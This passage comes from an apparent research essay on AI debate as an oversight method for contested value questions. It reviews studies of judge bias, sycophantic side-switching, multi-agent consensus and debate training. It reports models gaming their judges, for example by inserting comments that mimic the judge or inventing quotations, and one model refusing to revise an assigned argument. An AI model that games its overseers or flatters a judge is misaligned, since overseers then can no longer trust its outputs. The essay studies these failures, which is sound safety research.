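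The sincerity advantage doesn't always change which side wins more often. In the health service example, A wins most debates whichever model holds them, with 70% in one case and 55% in the other. The model's view decides which answer wins more often only when *t* lies between −*d* and *d*. With *d* at 0.32, these are questions on which neither side would win more than 58% of debates if the advantage cancelled out. On those questions, one answer would win most debates with one developer's model, and the opposite answer would win most with the other's. Real disagreements about values seem more likely than bribery to be this close, but the 2025 results don't show how many are.

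Same-model debate is also a common way to measure how well debate works. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) calculated judge accuracy from debates between copies of one model. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. With the strongest debaters, AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. A debater that has read the story usually knows the right answer, so any advantage from arguing for what it believes raises accuracy. Part of debate's measured success may therefore come from this advantage, which would favour the model's own view on a contested question.

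Two different models may still hold the same views, particularly if they come from one developer. A reader of the post by Elasky and colleagues noted that each pairing matched a debater and a judge from the same family, and that such models might share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues replied that they thought this was likely and planned to test pairings across families. Their concern was errors in code and logic, but models from one family may also share values. Pairing debaters known to hold opposed views would let *d* cancel, if developers can find such pairs.

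### Debaters that concede

None of this shows whether *d* is greater than zero. The experiment by Bilgin and colleagues, which held the side fixed and wrote the belief into the instructions, suggests that it is. One possible cause, suggested by older work on factual debates, is that debaters sometimes give up.

Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants, built on models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. The researchers attributed this to training from human feedback, which rewards honesty. They chose reading-comprehension questions partly because a long story has enough quotable material to make a wrong answer look plausible, and used the most tempting wrong answer for each question. On other datasets, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a debater might introduce a subtle error into its working to reach its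 assigned answer and then admit to the error. Changing the instructions did not prevent this.

Small details of the setup also affected how often models conceded. In one case, rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions led it to concede on another 3% of the questions. Concessions became more common when a second model criticised a debater's draft and asked for improvements, since a debater on the wrong side might be unable to answer the criticism. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument.

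Khan and colleagues point out that concessions inflate a judge's accuracy. If the debater on the wrong side always concedes, the judge is always right, but the procedure is useless when the model can't answer the question correctly itself. On a contested question, a concession makes the verdict depend on the model's prior view, and the judge may mistake the concession for a sign that one side has run out of good arguments.

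Occasional concessions could produce a noticeable advantage. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and models argue equally well for both unless they concede. If the misaligned debater concedes in 16% of debates and loses all of those, the aligned side wins 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58% overall. That is the same win rate that *d* = 0.32 produces on a balanced question, so a sincerity advantage of this size could arise even if insincere arguments are not weaker in general. Win rates can't distinguish the two explanations, but someone could read the transcripts, remove the debates with concessions, and check whether the advantage remains.

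Carro and colleagues banned conceding, which partly rules out concessions as an explanation for the advantage. Khan and colleagues found that telling debaters not to concede helped, but they had to combine it with other measures.

Some evidence suggests that arguments for the wrong side can improve. Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a separate model rated most convincing. This helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, which leaves more room for improvement on the incorrect side.

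In debate, the same kind of selection increased the correct answer's lead, probably because the better debater on the correct side could quote the story against its opponent. No passage can settle a contested question, so the result there might look more like consultancy, with the sincerity advantage shrinking as debaters become more skilled. These experiments don't test this directly, and the models are now several generations old.

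### Sincere and assigned advocacy in people

Psychologists have long asked whether a group benefits as much from a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against the majority, as from a member who really disagrees. One of them, Charlan Nemeth, described two of her experiments on this question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In one experiment, each participant discussed a personal injury case by computer with what appeared to be three other people, whose messages were in fact scripted. Participants all wanted to award low compensation, and one of the scripted group members argued for a high award. Some participants were told that this was the dissenter's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to argue for it, but the arguments were identical. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered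 both sides of the case. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original position.

The other experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem and counted the solutions that participants proposed after eight rounds of discussion. The devil's advocate's own opinion was either unknown, known to disagree with the assigned position, or known to agree with it. None of these three versions improved the number or quality of solutions. A sincere dissenter improved both, even compared with the devil's advocate who was known to hold the same opinion and typed the same words.

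These results seem to favour sincerity, but they apply less directly to AI debate than they first appear to. The arguments were identical, so the benefit came entirely from what listeners knew about the speaker. In the 2025 experiment, Haiku was not told which debater believed its side, so this effect could not have helped the aligned debaters. In addition, the human experiments measured the quality of people's thinking, which a dissenter can improve without persuading anyone.

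Human judges who know that the debaters' roles are assigned may treat a challenge to their own opinion as a performance. Carro and colleagues suggest telling judges about the advantage of arguing from belief, but this might make the problem worse by encouraging judges to guess whether the debaters are sincere instead of following their arguments.

Assigned dissent can sometimes help, though. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly decided how to allocate money between two alternatives. Groups whose members began with different preferences showed less escalation, the tendency to keep backing a losing option, when one member played devil's advocate. The role seems to have helped where some real disagreement already existed, and two copies of one model would lack that disagreement.

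Competitive debating is closer to AI debate because the organisers assign sides and the speakers want to win. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international competitions that randomly assigned experienced debaters to sides. The debaters came to believe in the side they had to argue, and neither an hour of opposing arguments nor a tenfold increase in payments for accurate answers removed the effect.

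Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries, who argued 19 motions on subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union. After only 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they thought facts favouring the motion were to be true. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, with a gap of about 6 points. Their willingness to give money to a related charity barely changed. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies.

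Human debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores from the adjudicators. This is the nearest human equivalent of the 2025 finding, and it could be confounded in the same way by one side being easier to argue. If most debaters believe in the easier side, those assigned to it will more often believe what they argue and will also score higher. Comparing debaters who argue the same side of the same motion removes this problem, but preparation could still confound the result, because a debater who finds good arguments may become both more convinced and more likely to win.

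An earlier laboratory experiment, described in *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), offers cleaner evidence that conviction itself helps. The researchers manipulated how confident people were about their performance on an intelligence test, then had them try to convince others that they had done well. More confident people were more persuasive, through both their words and non-verbal signals. A text debate has no tone of voice or facial expression, so an AI debater could gain from conviction only through its words.

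Self-persuasion also complicates the simple model, which treats a debater as either sincere or not. People assigned to the side they oppose begin to believe in it before they speak, which would make them partly sincere and reduce *d*. Carro and colleagues recorded their models' views only before the debates, so their results can't show whether a model's view also shifts as it argues. An easy way to find out would be to ask each debater for its own answer again after the final round, with the transcript still in its context.

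## The judge's own values

Even if researchers knew each debater's view before and after the final round, the verdict would still depend on the judge. Suppose the judge in the health service debate already favours many cheap treatments. The debater arguing for them only has to keep the judge's support, while its opponent has three short turns to change the judge's mind. If the judge's preference is strong enough, it decides the outcome before the first argument, though the transcript will look like that of any other debate.

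### How often the judge chose the same answer

For each question in the 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues measured the share of the judge's verdicts that went to its most frequent answer. An even split would be 50%, and always choosing the same answer would be 100%. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged between 77.7% and 85.9%, depending on the format. The researchers suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

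These scores need a baseline, because even a judge that tossed a coin would rarely split a handful of verdicts evenly. The baseline in the last column is calculated from the number of verdicts and doesn't come from the paper.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Haiku's average | Average from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61.3% |
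| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58.1% |

Haiku was well above the baseline in all three formats, by about 25 points in the debates but only 14 in consultancy. In consultancy, four models each argued both sides of a question, so a judge that believed every consultant would have scored 50%. Haiku chose its more frequent answer in about 6.2 of the eight sessions. If it accepted all four consultants who argued for that answer, it rejected roughly two of the four who argued against it.

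When Haiku heard only the case against the answer it usually chose, it changed sides about half the time. It kept that answer more often in debates, where one side always defended it. Hearing both sides may protect a judge from a persuasive but one-sided adviser, but it may also make the judge more likely to keep its initial view.

None of this proves that Haiku favored one side before the debates, since a side that is easy to defend, such as refusing the bribe, would also win consistently. Carro and colleagues recorded the debaters' prior views but not Haiku's.

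Showing the same arguments to a different judge would test the influence of the judge's own values better than comparing Haiku's verdicts with its answers outside a debate. If the second judge consistently picks the other answer, the difference must come from the judges. The researchers could have asked Haiku each question several times without a debate, but on a question like the bribe its answers and verdicts would match anyway.

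### The same positions before differently trained models

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. Each model stated its position on 62 propositions from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social issues. It then discussed each proposition for five turns with a simulated user who argued for or against it. Other models labelled whether the tested model accepted the user's argument.

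The researchers varied the user's political outlook separately from the side the user defended. For example, a left-wing user and a right-wing user could both oppose a tax increase, one because it would burden workers and the other because the state was overreaching. By the last turn, the models accepted 68.4% of arguments for progressive positions and 26.7% of arguments for conservative ones. The gap could be due to the progressive positions being easier to defend.

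But the user's outlook also mattered when the position stayed the same. The models accepted arguments for conservative positions 37.0% of the time from left-wing users and 10.8% of the time from radical-right users. Across both kinds of position, left-wing users had a 13.6-percentage-point advantage over right-wing users after statistical adjustment. The models also favoured left-wing users when two users argued opposite sides in the same conversation, which is closer to a debate.

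Elbouanani and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on articles about the same 52,304 subjects, one copy on Wikipedia and the other on Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia whose political content is further to the right. Left-wing users had a 13.1-point advantage with the first copy and a 1.2-point disadvantage with the second. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. The propositions and user profiles were the same for both copies, so the training text changed which arguments the models accepted, and the strength of each side's case can't explain the difference.

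These were fairly small models taking part in conversations, and a frontier model told to judge impartially might behave differently. A judge's lean can also depend on how researchers measure it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums and found that the usual left-wing lean on questionnaires did not predict their votes. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. As judges, they might favour whichever debater defended the status quo, and a left-right questionnaire might not reveal this.

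A judge may also misplace the political center. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three AI judges scored political replies, with positive numbers for the left and negative ones for the right. A clearly left-leaning reply averaged 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, but a reply written to be balanced scored 15.5.

People's own beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) asked participants about eight political claims, such as whether abortion should be legal, and then had them rate an argument for each. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their own beliefs affected the ratings at least as much as the argument's quality did. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 840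 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

AI judges don't simply reproduce these human leanings. Elbouanani and colleagues also replayed debates from Debate.org, a website where readers voted for the winner, and the models preferred the readers' choice in only 56.9% of cases. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models with people on whether an argument would change their view, and found only slight agreement. A developer who replaces human judges with an AI model should therefore expect different verdicts, even if both judges try to be fair.

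### Judges that resemble the debaters

A judge's bias is harder to notice when the debaters share it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key, so their marks depended on their own knowledge.

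The researchers measured similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and *c*_exp is the probability expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree about 81% of the time, mostly because both were right. If they actually agree 87% of the time, κ is about 0.30, so they share more mistakes than their accuracy would predict.

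All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, with 51% against 41%.

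One likely reason is that a judge can't spot a mistake it would make itself. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so using a stronger judge may not solve the problem. On contested questions, the equivalent of a shared mistake is a shared prior view. Researchers can count how often two models agree on such questions, but they can't calculate κ this way because *c*_exp depends on accuracy.

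Later studies have looked at whether judges favour their own model family. This is hard to measure because a judge from a strong family may prefer that family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed this by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. All four families tested did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

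Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of their own family's answers more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity with the text accounts for much of it. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish cause.

The preference also appears in more specialised tasks. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges ranked the same answers. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own families. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no such preference in any of three families after accounting for human ratings and the scores of other judges.

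When both debaters are the same model, a judge's general preference for one model family's writing should cancel out, since it helps both debaters equally. But if a developer trains the debater and the judge to hold similar values, the judge will tend to favour the side the debater sincerely agrees with. The verdict can then follow the model's prior view even if both debaters argue equally well.

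A sincerity advantage would add to the effect of the judge's lean. The illustrative values from earlier were 0.32 for the sincerity advantage and 0.41 for the judge's lean. With these values and evenly balanced sides, the model's preferred answer wins about 67% of debates if the judge leans towards it and 48% if the judge leans equally strongly the other way. An observer might take the first judge's verdict as independent support for the model's view, although both models learned that view in similar training.

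### Debaters that switch to the judge's side

When the judge disagrees with a debater, the debater may do better by abandoning its own view. In the 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues asked a model which side it wanted to defend before each sequential debate and consultancy. They told it to persuade a judge, whom they described as having an outlook that conflicted with the model's prior view. In one example, the model put duty ahead of retribution, and the researchers described the judge as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice.

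The models often switched to the side that the described judge would favour. They switched much less often when the instructions didn't describe a judge (p < 0.0001). Having an opponent didn't consistently reduce switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often in debate than in consultancy, but o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

A model may switch sides without changing its view, because it was instructed to win. If winning is its only goal, it should switch whenever matching the judge's lean would help it more than the sincerity advantage. This behaviour, which Carro and colleagues call sycophancy, moves the verdict towards the judge's opinion, whereas the sincerity advantage moves it towards the model's.

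The experiment doesn't show how well flattery works, because the debaters wrote for the described judge but Haiku decided the outcome. A model arguing for its misaligned side might have appealed to revenge, expecting a vindictive judge, and made Haiku less likely to choose that side. Some of the aligned side's advantage in these formats could have come from this mismatch. The transcripts would show how often debaters relied on the description.

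If both debaters choose the answer they know the judge prefers, nobody argues for the alternative. Assigning sides prevents this, though debaters can still tailor their reasons to the judge. Training that rewards winning could make them better at tailoring.

Suppose the judge is a health official who favours a few costly treatments, and both debaters recommend funding them. The verdict goes against the model's own preference for funding many cheap ones. But the public learns no more from it than the official could have told them before the debate.

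### Judges with strong beliefs about facts

Debate can help even judges with strong beliefs when evidence can settle the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The judges could question the debaters and consultants, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

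| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate, partly because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Mainstream judges went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

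The two groups were about equally accurate before the debates, so their general outlook had little effect on how accurately they judged specific claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in masks could easily get this wrong, and could accept the correction without giving up their wider view. But someone who thinks the health service should put the sickest patients first could not accept the opposite verdict without giving up that view.

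The people whose accuracy improved in the 2026 follow-up by Carro and colleagues also brought prior beliefs to the debates, and about half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Participants who began with less confidence seemed to benefit slightly more, but the difference could be chance. Presentation alone can also sway human judges. In a study of 369 people, it shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

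Among AI judges that weren't told what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o showed no significant change, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the larger models probably knew most of the facts already.

The researchers also gave AI judges a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then changed as follows:

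| Assigned belief | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved Sonnet slightly further towards the belief it had been given, and consultancy moved it away. Haiku fit the same pattern in 2025, choosing the same answer more consistently in debate than in consultancy. Not every judge behaved this way. When given a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after debate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

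Part of this may come from how models follow instructions. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and models may weigh the two instructions differently. A value learned in training might be easier or harder to shift than an assigned one.

On contested questions, debate should still help judges with the factual parts and protect them from a single misleading adviser, but the gains in accuracy don't carry over to the value judgement. When Sonnet moved further towards a false belief, researchers could tell from the answer key that debate had made it worse, but they would have no such check if a judge became equally firm about funding many cheap treatments.

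Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges that imitated the human participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's age, politics, opinions on vaccines and other details. When the debaters knew these details, the imitators judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the people themselves. For checking facts, the imitators look like the best choice.

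The point of imitating someone on a contested question would be to reach their verdict. After debates, GPT-4o judges imitating specific people agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of claims, slightly less than the 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. Knowing someone's background and opinions did not help GPT-4o predict their verdict after a debate, even on questions where the evidence favoured one answer. It did help in consultancy, where personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

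## How discussion among agents and training on verdicts can strengthen a default view

In the debates described so far, the debaters keep their sides and only the judge can be persuaded. Developers also build systems with no judge, in which several AI agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate too, but it is more like a committee meeting. The outcome is the answer the agents settle on, so the model's prior view can prevail without a sincerity advantage or a judge that favors it.

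Suppose the health service asks several copies of one model to discuss its choice, and instructs each copy to speak for a different group of patients. If they agree on many cheap treatments, the result is a compromise between those groups only if each copy kept representing its group, but it will look like one even if the copies returned to the view they share.

### Partisan agents that drift

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found that agents drift back toward the model's default view. They had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat characters, then put one of each in a conversation with a "default" agent told only that it was an American. They ran 40 conversations each on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the conversation and after every round, each agent privately rated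 how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

The default agent barely moved, and the Democrat and Republican agents moved towards it. On three of the topics it started closer to the Democrat, so the Republican moved the most. On immigration it started between the two, and both moved towards it. Most of the change happened in the first round.

The partisan agents still drifted when the researchers removed the default agent, so its influence can't fully explain the drift. Even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate. People can become more polarised in like-minded groups, as Labour and Conservative supporters did in an English study that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

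These conversations can't distinguish an agent that changed its mind from one that gradually forgot its character, because both would produce the same ratings. But a further experiment shows that the underlying model sets the direction in which the ratings move. The researchers had Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, answer 100 political questions 20 times each in the character of a Republican, then trained it on those 2,000 answers. When they repeated the conversations with the original characters, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious than before. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

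Those models date from 2023. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) used somewhat newer ones, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, and a stricter format. A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another model scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a proposition, for example that the US should adopt strict gun control. The researchers ran ten debates on each of four topics.

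Again, the neutral agents were closer to the Democrats, and the Republicans generally moved towards them. But the drift was less regular than in 2024. On gun control, Republican agents at first became more favourable, then hardened their opposition. When two agents from one party talked with a neutral agent, their views sometimes became more extreme, as in human echo chambers. This happened with Republicans on immigration and with Democrats on abortion and gun violence.

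When the agents were told they were making their closing statements, the Republicans made a final move towards the Democrats on every topic except climate change, whereas without that announcement they kept moving to the right. Some of the drift may therefore come from asking an agent to sum up, which is what a developer would do to get an answer out of a discussion.

### An undecided copy as the audience

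*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) used a format closer to judged debate. Two copies of a model argued assigned sides of a statement for four turns while a third copy listened. The listener rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after the debate. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass Test, and the researchers added some conspiracy theories and nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

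When a debate gave equally good arguments for both sides, the listener often became more convinced of its original view, especially if that view was moderate. In an ordinary debate, a judge from the same model would probably also lean further towards the model's prior view.

There were many exceptions. Average shifts after a balanced debate ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points, depending on the model and the language of the debate. Some listeners changed sides, particularly those that started with strong views. On societal questions, GPT-4 moved further after a balanced debate than after one in which the copy defending its original view was told to argue badly. Confirmation bias alone would not easily explain that result.

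Rennard and colleagues also showed debates to 20 people, who changed their ratings less than the models did on most topics. None changed their rating on abortion by even one point. The participants were easier to persuade about nonsense and misinformation, where they presumably had less at stake.

### How conformity turns a slight lean into a consensus

Agents can converge without hearing any arguments. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in a group, from −1 when every agent chooses B to +1 when every agent chooses A. In simplified form, the balance after each round is

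*m*ₜ₊₁ = tanh(*km*ₜ + *b*).

Here *b* is each agent's own lean towards A, and *k* is the pull of the group. The pull grows with the agents' tendency to conform and with the number of other answers they see, and shrinks as their answers become more random.

For example, when *b* = 0.1, an agent on its own chooses A 55% of the time. A group of these agents settles at about 60% for A if *k* is 0.5 and about 95% if *k* is 1.5, even though each agent's own lean is the same in both cases. In a very large group, the change is abrupt and happens around *k* = 1, but it is more gradual in groups of the size developers actually use.

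Okawa's experiments are broadly consistent with this account. In the controlled tests, agents saw a list of the others' choices without reasons and then answered again. At low sampling temperatures, which make a model's answers less random, weak leanings grew into near-unanimity. In a more realistic test, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose investments, and at low temperatures an initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents reached weaker consensus than groups of three identical agents.

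The same process could turn several copies' mild preference for cheap treatments into a unanimous recommendation. The unanimity would reflect how much the copies conform, and adding more copies would make it look more impressive without adding information.

### Groups that settle somewhere else

When different models talk to each other, there is no single default view to drift to. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this with 1,000 everyday disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the disputes in pairs for up to four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to agree.

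When both models answered at the same time, they differed greatly in how often they abandoned their first verdict:

| Pair | Changed verdict | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2% | GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1% | Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6% | Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 disputes and later agreed on 290 of them. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only six times in all, at least 284 of those agreements were on its original verdict. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three models, finding the poster not at fault in 79–85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51–56% for the others. Discussion therefore spread GPT-4.1's default view to Gemini, apparently because GPT-4.1 changed its verdict less often.

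The results were very different when the models took turns. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately in nearly 90% of disputes. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%, well below their 66% agreement rate when answering independently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each verdict GPT-4.1 had read in the current round multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2. For Claude, the figure was 1.03, or practically no effect.

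A developer could make either model's view prevail by changing the speaking order, which has nothing to do with the merits of the dispute. The models' reasons also became more similar when they reached agreement, so a reader of the transcript might well conclude that one had convinced the other. The researchers ran each discussion only once and used models without extended reasoning, so newer models may behave differently.

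Groups of identical agents can also move away from the view they share. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The dilemmas were about whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule to benefit more people. Each group talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement, then each copy reflected privately and gave a final rating.

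In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion. Overall, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of about 1.8. GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a vehicle with a switch, discussion made no significant difference.

Human groups show a similar shift, which psychologists attribute to greater attention to consequences. The models' reasons for shifting seemed to vary by model and mostly differed from the human one. The extra rounds may also have contributed, since only models in groups had a six-round discussion before giving their ratings.

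The group ends up with a view that no copy held at the start, so discussion has not amplified the model's prior view. But the new view is no closer to what people endorse, and a developer who tested the model only on its own would not anticipate it. The health service's decision resembles an impersonal dilemma more than a personal one, so these results don't predict that discussion would make the copies more inclined to help the many.

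### How verdicts become rewards

A discussion changes the answers in one conversation. Training on verdicts changes the model itself, and so every later conversation.

Suppose the health service's question is part of the training. The model answers it many times, sometimes choosing A (many cheap treatments) and sometimes B (a few costly ones). Each time, a second copy of the model argues for the other answer and a judge picks the winner. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer wins and 0 if it loses. If A wins 70% of these debates, the average reward is 0.70 for answering A and 0.30 for answering B.

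In one simple form of reinforcement learning, each update adds the difference between these averages to the log-odds of answering A:

new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + (*r*_A − *r*_B).

The difference is 0.4, so each update multiplies the odds of answering A by *e*^0.4, or about 1.5. A model that starts at 50% has odds of 1. After five updates its odds are *e*², about 7.4, and it answers A 88% of the time. If A wins only 55% of debates, each update multiplies the odds by *e*^0.1, and after five updates the model answers A 62% of the time. These figures illustrate the mechanism, and no experiment has measured them.

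The second case is more worrying. A 55% win rate means that the judge found the two answers almost equally good, and someone reporting the debates honestly would call the question close. But 20 updates would bring the model to the same 88%, and further training would take it towards 100%, so that it gave the same answer almost every time.

The reward also contains no information about why A won. Suppose two developers each train a model on the same evenly balanced question with the same impartial judge, and the sincerity advantage is 0.32, as in the earlier illustration, so each model's preferred side wins 58% of the time. One model starts by answering A 80% of the time, and the other starts at 20%. After five updates they are at about 90% and 10%, so training has moved them further apart.

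Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which could slow this amplification. With a penalty of strength β, the standard result is that training stops once the log-odds of choosing A over B have moved by (*r*_A − *r*_B)/β. If β is 0.2, a 70% win rate takes the model from 50% to 88% in favour of A, and a 55% win rate takes it to 62%. The penalty limits amplification but doesn't reverse it. Win rates may also change during training. A model that becomes surer of A might argue for it better, or practice might make it equally good at defending B.

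If the developer assigns sides at random, a win rewards the model for arguing the side it was given, and doesn't directly reward choosing that side when a user asks. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (2024) had two agents debate controversial topics from opposite sides, then used their statements to train a model that could express either position on request. Training on debate transcripts can therefore widen the range of positions a model can argue, provided that it doesn't favour the winning side.

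### Debate training when the answers can be checked

Training on verdicts has had a clear benefit in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues set out to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. They compared their solver-and-critic debates with ordinary training, where the judge sees the solution without criticism.

Under ordinary training, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions got worse. The solver learned tricks such as inserting comments made to look like the judge's, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic present, the solver did not develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. It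 is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training led it back to solving the problems correctly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving them correctly was the easier way to win.

That explanation is reassuring for mathematics, where a correct solution is hard to attack and a judge can check at least some of the steps. On a contested question, it is easier to win by giving the answer the judge prefers. The same pressure that made a misleading solver honest could make a model drop one defensible view for another. Training would amplify the model's prior view if the judge shares it, and might replace it if the judge leans the other way.

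Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but they earned reward only when the solver lost, so they learned to attack whether or not the solution was correct. They often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. On value questions, the same change might shrink the sincerity advantage, to the extent that the advantage comes from debaters giving up on the side they disagree with.

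But critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for subtle points. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solutions, and the judge often accepted them as real. Without an answer key, such tricks would be harder to notice.

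The researchers list value judgements among the tasks that most need debate training, but leave them to future work. Elasky and colleagues also warn against assuming that their results on code and logic apply to less clear-cut subjects.

### Training on moral arguments

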